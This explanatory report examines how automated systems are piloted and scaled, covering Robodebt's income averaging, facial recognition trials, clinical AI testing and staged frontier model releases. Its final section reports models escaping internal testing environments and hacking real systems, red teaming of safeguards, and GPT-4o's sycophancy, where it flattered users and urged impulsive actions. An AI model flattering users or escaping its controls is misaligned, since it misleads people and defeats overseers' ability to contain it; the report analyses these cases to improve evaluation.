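Pilots also receive unusual attention. Managers pick willing staff, the supplier's engineers are on hand, and everyone knows somebody will read the results. That attention can fade quickly. In Shreveport's predictive policing trial, overtime on the forecast patrols fell by two-thirds within seven months.

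Other responses take longer to appear than most pilots last. Staff learn which warnings they can ignore, or stop checking advice that is usually right. The people being assessed adapt too. Thieves may avoid a street once they know it has cameras, and honest claimants may give up on a benefit that has become too hard to claim. Staff also improve with practice and suppliers fix faults, so full use can turn out better than the pilot.

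Even if the error rate stays the same, a higher volume of decisions can produce more errors than a team can correct. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a pilot with 1,000 decisions a week produces 20 errors, and a team that can correct 50 a week keeps up. At 20,000 decisions a week, the same system produces 400 errors, and the team falls behind by 350 a week. After ten weeks, a person who reports a mistake joins a queue of 3,500 and waits more than a year for a correction.

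### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme went through a pilot, a manual programme and a limited online release, but still ended in refunds of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover money it thought it had overpaid. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the scheme by the royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

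The method used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. The department compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as though the person had earned the average.

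A hypothetical example shows how this creates a false debt. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman works from July to December, loses her job, and claims the benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 for the Australian financial year, which runs from July to June.

| | July to December | January to June |
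|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | $50 |

Averaging her income puts her benefit at 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the department demands back the other $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises that to $6,435.

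The correct dates of employment would have prevented this debt, but employers did not have to provide them. Even correct dates do not help someone with irregular work. A casual worker who is on the benefit all year, earns $2,600 in each of six fortnights and earns nothing in the other 20 is entitled to 20 × $500 = $10,000. Averaging spreads the earnings to $600 a fortnight, which reduces the calculated benefit to 26 × $250 = $6,500 and creates a false debt of $3,500. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment, for example if someone's earnings alternate between nothing and $200.

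Most people the scheme targeted had irregular earnings. Only 2 to 6 per cent of people on the two main benefits involved had stable earnings, according to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024). Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation).

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

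Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year it chose the 20,000 or so files that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment, and an officer examined each one. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe the steps in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The officer asked for payslips and, if the person had none, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average a year's earnings only after trying every other way to find the real figures.

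Robodebt removed most of this work and made recipients prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five or more years in the past. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

| Stage | Cases | What happened without a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2015 | About 20,000 a year | An officer sought records from the employer |
| Pilot, May to June 2015 | 1,000, then 1,600 | Staff applied the tax office figures |
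| Manual programme, from July 2015 | About 100,000 | Staff applied the tax office figures |
| Limited online release, from July 2016 | About 1,000 | The system averaged earnings |
| Full online system, from September 2016 | About 20,000 letters a week | The system averaged earnings |

Under the old process, officers completed about 385 reviews a week. If 60 per cent of people ignored the new letters, 12,000 of the 20,000 cases sent out each week would have no explanation. At the old rate, officers would have needed 31 weeks to investigate one week's unexplained cases. The projected savings depended on officers not investigating them. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

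By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through it. Staff had to be hired on short-term contracts to deal with the enquiries.

The department also expected too much money from the expansion. It had identified 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years and projected large savings from pursuing them. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year, and the commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining cases differed from the reviewed ones, much as patients outside the pilot ward differed from those in it.

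The new system's results should have looked suspicious, because it was working through weaker cases than the old process but finding debts about three times as often. Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that only about a quarter of the people who received notices under the old process owed anything. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the department's figure that about 80 per cent of letters sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. The more serious errors were among that 80 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent that critics called an error rate, because the system treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt.

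### What the pilots found

The 2015 Robodebt pilot tested a manual version of the process while the online platform was still being built. About 60 per cent of the people in it did not respond, far more than had been budgeted for. Some had not claimed a benefit for years and had probably moved house. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote in May 2015 that people who did not make contact were thought to be "satisfied with the information in the letter". Ryman later accepted at a hearing that some might never have received the letter.

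The department's own analysis in 2014 had already found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but the finding was still a clear warning. Most recipients did not reply, so if the department applied averaging to everyone who did not reply, most people in the scheme would receive a debt that was probably wrong.

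Robodebt is therefore an unusual example of a pilot failing to predict what happened at scale, because the pilot's most important finding came true. Nobody had to act on that finding. A Cabinet committee had approved the scheme in March 2015, before the pilot began, and the manual programme started on 1 July as planned. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but according to an email that November, it would not go to her. In its report, the commission considers two explanations, that she had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or that her staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

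The online release went much the same way. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the launch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports evidence from Scott Britton, a manager who had resisted going live. He learned while on leave in September 2016 that the department had ended the pilot and launched the full system anyway.

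A slower expansion would have caused little delay. If the department had started with 1,000 letters a week and doubled the number each month, it would have reached 20,000 in just over four months. It could have checked a sample of debts before each increase and stopped if the debts were wrong.

### A flaw that no pilot could cure

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The department could use an average if other evidence showed that the person's earnings were steady, but the average alone could not establish a debt. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that the proposed method might not be consistent with the legislation. The submission to Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

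A pilot could have shown how often averaging gave the wrong amount, but a good result would not have made the scheme lawful. Even if averaging had been right for nine people in ten, the department would have had no legal basis for demanding money from the tenth just because they had not replied. Parliament could have changed the law, but the change would have had to apply retrospectively to benefits people had received years earlier.

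The Australian government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared such a debt invalid. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The royal commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison,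 had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

Those findings concern what officials told each other and the Ombudsman, not the design of the pilot, but they are relevant to what any trial can achieve. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the online system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. Ministers cited that report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

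### Measuring after expansion

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. An auditor can do little without data on how often the system is wrong and what would have happened without it, so an agency has to keep collecting both after the pilot ends.

To keep measuring the benefit, an organisation can continue to withhold the system from a small, randomly chosen share of cases. A trial that leaves 10 per cent of cases without the system needs about 2.8 times as many cases in total as one that splits them evenly, because the variance of the measured difference is roughly proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. General use can supply the extra cases. For example, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent takes about 34,000 independent patients in two equal groups.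 With 10 per cent held back, it takes about 94,000, of whom about 9,400 go without the system. If the benefit becomes clear, the organisation can shrink the comparison group or end it.

Checking Robodebt's output would have been more informative than withholding the system. Each week, officers could have picked 100 debts calculated by income averaging at random and checked them against payroll records. This would have used about a quarter of the old process's capacity, and one week's sample would have been enough to show that most of the amounts were wrong.

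Organisations can also set a drift alarm, which warns them when performance gets worse. Suppose a hospital checks 400 random decisions a week and normally finds 20 errors. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each week it adds the number of errors and subtracts 25, resetting the score to zero if it goes negative. It investigates when the score reaches 15. With 20 errors a week on average, false alarms will come less than once in ten years. If the average rises to 30, the alarm will usually go off in about four weeks. This method, called a cumulative sum chart, detects a modest but lasting change sooner than a rule triggered only by one very bad week.

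A warning is useful only if someone with authority acts on it. Human Services set up a process for tracking complaints about the online system in November 2016, two months after the full launch, and complaints about debts and data matching almost tripled in December. Karen Harfield, the manager then responsible for the rollout, told the royal commission that in early January she suggested declaring a major incident and checking whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. She said her superior angrily dismissed the idea.

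### Testing a system that keeps changing

A supplier can replace the language model inside a hospital's software without the product looking any different. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new model, a revised prompt or updated reference documents can change how a product behaves without any visible change to its code. Zhou recommends regression tests, which run each new version on a fixed set of questions with known answers.

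When a hospital tests an update on saved cases, the average score can hide new faults. For example, a new version might correct 40 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 cases but get 25 others wrong that the old version got right, raising the score by 1.5 percentage points. If the corrections concern the wording of letters and the new mistakes concern drug doses, the hospital should reject the update. It should therefore read every case where the two versions give different answers. It should also add recent cases regularly so that the test cases still resemble its patients.

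How much of the original trial to repeat depends on the size of the change. A regression test may be enough for a small correction to a prompt, but a new underlying model calls for another silent run and a limited period of live use, since staff may respond differently to its advice. Companies face the same decision on a larger scale when they update frontier models.

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) think that the usual "linear model", in which developers train a system, freeze it, deploy it and then watch for deterioration, is a poor fit for clinical language models. These models can keep adapting to new data and user feedback, and their effects also depend on the prompts, the interface and how clinicians work with them. Under "dynamic deployment", a hospital would evaluate the model and these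 other factors as one system, allow the system to change during use, and continuously measure how each change affects results. The proposal borrows from adaptive clinical trials, which change their treatments or the share of patients who receive each one according to rules fixed in advance.

A trial that allows updates reflects how hospitals will use language models better than a trial of a single frozen version, and it would let hospitals correct faults sooner. But frequent changes leave little evidence about any one version, as with Waymo's cars. Suppose a system goes through ten versions during a trial of 20,000 patients, and each version is tested on 1,000 patients treated with it and 1,000 treated without it. If one version doubled the rate of treatment failure from 2 to 4 per cent, the trial would have about a three in four chance of detecting the harm. If the rate rose to 2.5 per cent,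 the chance would be about one in nine.

A system that adapts to clinicians' ratings may also learn to give advice they like, and the Kenyan and Nigerian studies found that approval and better notes did not reliably mean healthier patients. Dynamic deployment therefore needs a randomised comparison group throughout, a record of which version each patient encountered, and a limit on how much the system can change before it goes back to silent running. These conditions make it a demanding form of trial, but without them a hospital would have no good way to tell improvement from drift.

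### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Long use of AI can also change the people it assists. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight bowel growths during examinations and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

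| Examinations | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Three months after AI arrived, unaided | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Three months after AI arrived, with AI | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The fall in unaided detection, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, was statistically significant. The doctors may have become less attentive without the software to guide them. But this before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as the one in Croydon. The number of examinations rose by 74 per cent between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate with AI was also below the original 28.4 per cent, which suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. Three months is also too short to show what happens after years of use.

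If the loss of skill is real, results from a retained comparison group become harder to interpret. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 3 percentage points more patients than they did without it, but in about 3 points fewer than they had before the software arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. The first comparison estimates what the centres would lose by switching the software off now, while the second is a rough guide to whether introducing it was a good idea. If unaided doctors keep getting worse, the first comparison will make the software look increasingly valuable even if its performance never improves.

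A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors or centres to keep working without AI and compare everyone's unaided performance every few months. Hospitals that already use the software could at least schedule regular sessions without it and track the results. They need this information because withdrawing a faulty system is safe only if their doctors can still do the job without it.

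## Who runs the trial, and whose consent and permission it needs

Two outside evaluations of London's facial recognition trials of 2016 to 2019 reached very different conclusions. The National Physical Laboratory, commissioned by the Metropolitan Police, concluded that the technology would help officers stop dangerous people and make London safer. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for judging how useful the technology was. Yeung and Li call the laboratory's conclusion "methodologically indefensible", because nobody had counted the wanted people the cameras missed or said in advance what would count as success. The laboratory also compared the cameras favourably with police manhunts without including the cost of the equipment.

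An evaluator is independent if its income, its access to data and its right to publish do not depend on a favourable result. The agency usually pays for the work, so the contract should settle the fee and the right to publish before anyone knows the results. Partial independence also helps. For example, outside physicians graded the notes in Penda and OpenAI's own study of AI Consult. If researchers have a financial stake, as several did in the Los Angeles predictive policing trial, they should at least disclose it to readers.

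### Preregistration and full publication

An independent researcher can still choose the most flattering result. Preregistration makes that harder because researchers publish their main outcome measure, comparison, planned sample size and method of analysis before collecting data. They can still analyse the data in other ways, but readers can see which analyses they had planned.

The German police tested three facial recognition products at a Berlin station in 2017 and 2018 without first defining what would count as efficient. According to Yeung and Li, the interior ministry announced an accuracy of 80 per cent, while the actual success rates ranged from 12 to 65.8 per cent. A tester with three products can report, for example, the best product's rate, the average, or the share of volunteers whom at least one product recognised. If each product recognised half the volunteers and the products'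 errors were independent, at least one product would recognise 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent of the volunteers.

Medical research offers some evidence that preregistration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Ordinary treatment had also improved by then, making it harder to beat, but that probably does not explain the whole drop.

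Publishing every trial's results also protects against selective reporting of successes. Suppose 40 police forces each test a system that has no effect, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. On average, two will find a significant difference, one of them in the system's favour. If only that force publishes, the others will read about one successful trial and no failures.

### What an outside evaluator needs to see

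The evaluator of a camera trial needs every alert with its score, the watchlist and software settings at the time, what officers did next, and the same outcome records for the comparison cases, not just a summary of arrests. The records need dates because police often change the system during a trial. London's watchlists ranged from 42 people to 2,401, and most of the arrests came after the lists grew.

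Evaluators also need permission to run their own tests. Cardiff University researchers evaluating South Wales Police's trials added a controlled test of image quality, and the force changed its watchlists as a result.

Agencies sometimes overstate privacy as a reason for refusing access. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests of its welfare model on its own data and shared only the totals with them. Commercial secrecy is harder to get around, because an evaluator can measure a system's error rates without its source code or training data but may need both to find out why it fails. An agency should secure rights of access before it buys, when the supplier has more reason to agree.

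### The written standards

Clinical researchers have the most detailed standards. In 2020, SPIRIT-AI (for trial plans) and CONSORT-AI (for published results) extended older checklists for randomised trials. Under both, researchers should identify the version of the software, explain how staff use its output and describe how they will analyse its errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in live care, where researchers may still be changing the system. All three are guidelines on reporting, so researchers can comply without a stopping rule if they report that they had none.

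A 2025 paper by You et al. proposes that hospitals test AI systems in a sequence modelled on drug trials, with phases for safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. The effectiveness phase compares the system with existing practice.

For American police, NAIAC ranks six kinds of test, from a matched case study up to a randomised trial in which officers do not know whether a recommendation came from the AI. It tells agencies to use the highest-ranking method they can support. It also encourages them to measure as many outcomes as could be useful but does not require them to name a main one, so they could pick a favourable result afterwards. An agency could skip its own test if another agency had tested the tool under the same use policy and in similar conditions.

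NAIAC based its proposals on a White House memo that the Office of Management and Budget replaced in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. The new memo requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it. AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo exempts pilots from these requirements if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks them, and people can opt in where possible. The exemption makes pilots easier to run, but it relaxes the rules when the agency knows least about the system.

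The AI supplement to the Magenta Book, the UK government's manual on evaluation, advises departments to plan the evaluation early and to use a randomised trial where feasible. The European Union regulates trials directly through Article 60 of its AI Act.

| Standard | Outcomes | Comparison | Stopping | Publication | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Name the main one in advance and report changes | Explain the choice | Describe planned looks and any stopping rule | Registration, plan and results | Only if a journal or funder insists |
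| DECIDE-AI | Safety, errors and how users behave | Not required | No rule, but report changes to the system | Full report of the early study | Only if a journal or funder insists |
| You and colleagues | Safety first, then benefit | Existing practice, in phase three | No fixed rule | No requirement | No |
| NAIAC | Accuracy, bias, costs and effects on the public | A baseline without the tool | Planned length only | Plan and results, even if the agency rejects the tool | No |
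| M-25-21 | Expected benefits and risks | No control group required | End high-impact uses that do not comply | A public list of uses | Yes, for federal agencies, with waivers |
| UK guidance | Intended and unintended effects | Randomised where feasible | No fixed rule | Expected | No |
| Article 60 | Objectives and methods, in an approved plan | Not required | Time limit, and action after serious incidents | Final outcomes go to the regulator | Yes |

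Neither of the two standards that bind public agencies or their suppliers requires a comparison group, so an agency could comply fully with either and still not learn whether its system works.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk systems, including many for policing and welfare, before they go on the market. The provider, usually the developer, must send a national regulator a plan stating the test's objectives, methods, location, participants and length. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why.

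People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. After a serious incident, the provider must act immediately to limit the harm, or else suspend or end the test. Regulators can inspect without warning. These rules protect participants well, but the public may learn little, because the Article does not require the provider to publish its results. Police tests go into a non-public section of the EU's database.

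Participants must normally give informed consent. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on participants. This seems to rule out the exception for a trial like London's, in which officers stopped and arrested people. A force could still run the software without acting on its results, or recruit volunteers. Article 60 also leaves in place the Act's ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public.

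Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They extended Article 60 to AI in some products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, which now includes machinery.

The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as policing and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 60, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026.

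Until December 2027, the supplier of a welfare algorithm needs approval to test it before sale, but can sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements. After that date, the requirements will apply to a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A supplier in a hurry therefore has a reason to skip the test and sell the system to its first users instead.

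### Volunteers, signs and people with no alternative

Consent is easiest to obtain in a test of accuracy. Berlin recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase of its trial, gave each a €25 gift card, and gave Apple Watches to a few who passed the cameras most often. The volunteers carried transmitters so that testers would know when the software had missed them. But Yeung and Li report that nobody had told the volunteers that the transmitters also recorded their speed and the temperature, so their consent was not fully informed.

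A trial that relies on volunteers can also easily be too small. The city of Nice declared a three-day trial at its 2019 carnival a success, although only eight people supplied photographs for one part of it. Even if the software recognised all eight, its true recognition rate could have been as low as 69 per cent, because software with that rate would still recognise all eight about 5 per cent of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

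Other passengers at the Berlin station had not volunteered. Blue and white stickers marked a route around the cameras, but critics doubted that everyone noticed or understood them. In the first few London trials, people had no way to avoid the cameras. Some officers later treated avoiding them as suspicious, although briefings at Stratford had told them not to. In Romford, a man who covered his face was fined for disorderly behaviour.

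A sign can notify people of police cameras, but it doesn't obtain their consent. People have a real choice only if they see the sign in time, have another convenient route and face no suspicion for taking it. But wanted people can take that route too, so a force that offers a real opt-out may find few of the people it is looking for. Its trial would then provide little evidence of how cameras without an opt-out would perform. It makes more sense to measure accuracy with volunteers, and to run any later trial on real suspects under clear legal authority, with limits that the public can see and challenge.

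Someone applying for welfare has even less choice. An applicant who needs the money may agree to anything the agency asks, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that they agreed freely. The agency could let applicants choose a caseworker's decision instead, with the same payment and no extra delay, and randomly assign only those willing to have either method. If it can't offer that choice, an independent ethics committee should decide whether the trial is justified. Medical research rules already allow such committees to waive individual consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impossible.

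### The Bridges ruling

The leading English case on these questions arose from a police pilot. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The force announced deployments on social media, put up large signs and handed out cards. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had no warning until he was within ten feet of a camera van in Cardiff. He sued, lost in 2019 and appealed.

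In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds. The court's *Press Summary* (2020) explains that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was also deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy.

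The third ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy might discriminate. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal's judgment, describes the force's evidence. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. Of those alerts, 208 were false, 84 for women and 124 for men. The court replied that he did not know how many women and men had walked past the cameras. Without those counts, the rates of false alerts for women and men cannot be compared.

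| Crowd | Women wrongly matched | Men wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Half women | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| One quarter women | 0.34% | 0.17% |

The same alerts could mean that the system was worse for men, or that it was twice as bad for women. The force could not tell which, because it immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match, to protect their privacy. A test with volunteers would have avoided this problem.

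The manufacturer said that its training data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details. The court thought this secrecy might be understandable but held that the force still had a duty to check for bias. An officer reviewed every match, but the court said this was not enough, since people also make mistakes in identifying strangers. The lower court had accepted that the force could keep reviewing the question during the trial. The appeal judges disagreed and said that finding out about possible bias is, if anything, more important before or during a trial.

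The court noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, and it did not ban live facial recognition. It rejected Bridges's argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, reasoning that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The judges counted "anticipated" benefits as well as actual ones, so the force did not need to prove that the cameras reduced crime. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

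The ruling therefore made police responsible for checking for bias and writing clearer rules, but let them expand a system without evidence that it works. Yeung and Li point out that the ruling also did not settle how serious an offence must be to justify putting someone on a watchlist. Lawyers and officials have since disagreed about whether the judgment supports or undermines police use of the technology in general.

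### Whether medical standards are too slow and costly

Public agencies can reasonably object to being held to the same trial standards as drug companies. A small police force has no statisticians, and by the time a three-year trial ends, the software it tested may no longer be on sale. Strict rules could also lead agencies to buy the system without a trial.

The parts of a medical trial that make its results trustworthy often take little time or money, however. Publishing a plan costs almost nothing. In Los Angeles, randomisation only meant choosing between two maps each day, and the Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks. Outcomes that take years to appear require long trials, but an unstructured pilot would need at least as long to measure them.

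Unstructured pilots cost money too. The trial at London's stations had cost £320,000 by September 2026 without an arrest from facial recognition. Suppose a proper comparison would add £100,000 to the pilot of a system that would cost £5 million to deploy in full. If a useless system would waste the whole £5 million, the comparison pays for itself by reducing the chance of deploying one by 2 percentage points.

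The lack of expertise and the small number of cases in any one town are more serious problems. NAIAC proposes that the federal government fund trials across several police departments, including equipment and research teams. Sharing a trial would spread the cost and provide more cases than any single department could.

Not every tool needs this much testing. But if a system can get someone arrested or stop their income, the agency should have to meet the evidence requirements before expanding its use, whether or not the agency called the first stage a trial. Otherwise an agency could avoid the requirements by not running a trial.

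## How frontier models are released in stages

A company that releases a frontier model in stages can stop between stages if something goes wrong. Whether it stops depends on what it measures and whether anyone has specified beforehand which results would be bad enough to halt the release. The company usually designs and runs the tests itself.

### From staff to the public

In 2025 and 2026, companies commonly first gave a new model to their own staff and outside testers. Some then gave access to selected partners or a small share of users before releasing the model to everyone. Many releases skip a stage.

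| Stage | What the company looks at | Compared with | What could stop or reverse the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff's impressions and unauthorised actions by the model | The previous model | Weak monitoring or controls |
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Thresholds in the company's safety framework | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards |
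| Selected partners | Usefulness for one purpose and signs of misuse | Often nothing | The company's judgment |
| Partial rollout | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users of the old version | Worse results than the old version |
| General release | Complaints and signs of harm | The old version's record | A decision to restore the old version |

Internal use is riskier than silent running in a hospital, because staff act on what the model produces and the model may run programs itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments in the summer of 2026 and some hacked into real systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that to slow down, the company limited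 its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

In red teaming, outside testers try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. Anthropic has gone further by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This should let them check how the company's controls work in practice, which testers cannot do if they can only send questions to the model. But testers can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

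A partial rollout can produce better evidence than most police or hospital pilots. Software can randomly assign users to the old or new version for almost nothing, so an A/B test of the two is a randomised controlled trial that can have millions of participants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures the company uses in these tests, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. These measure whether people like the model, but not whether its answers help them.

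### What the safety frameworks promise

Several companies have published safety frameworks that are supposed to settle in advance when a model is too dangerous to release. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have safeguards of matching strength before it goes ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it does not specify how low the probability of such harm must be, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results justify release.

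Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a release.

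These scores measure written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires. Some flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But flexible commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Under several frameworks, companies also judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so one company's careless release could lower the standard for the rest.

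California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promises to pause at a specific test score is easier to fine than one that promises to consider pausing, so the law may discourage companies from being as precise as a stopping rule requires.

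### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

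Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour.

| Evidence | Result | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored questions | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Ratings did not separate helpful answers from flattering ones |
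| Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered people using the model to do harm. OpenAI also ran some tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and a few experts' unease. It relied on the results, which it later called the "wrong call". They were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used user ratings both to train the model and to test it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. A test with more participants would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

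OpenAI already had a written standard against sycophancy, but no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

The company could have run a basic test in an afternoon. Testers could write 1,000 questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion, put them to both versions, and count how often each version agrees. If the old version agreed 10 per cent of the time and the new one 15 per cent, a test of this size would detect the difference more than nine times in ten.

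OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday there was clearly a problem, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the update to 1 per cent of them over the weekend, at most about 5 million people would have used it. That would probably still have been enough to reveal such a noticeable change in tone.

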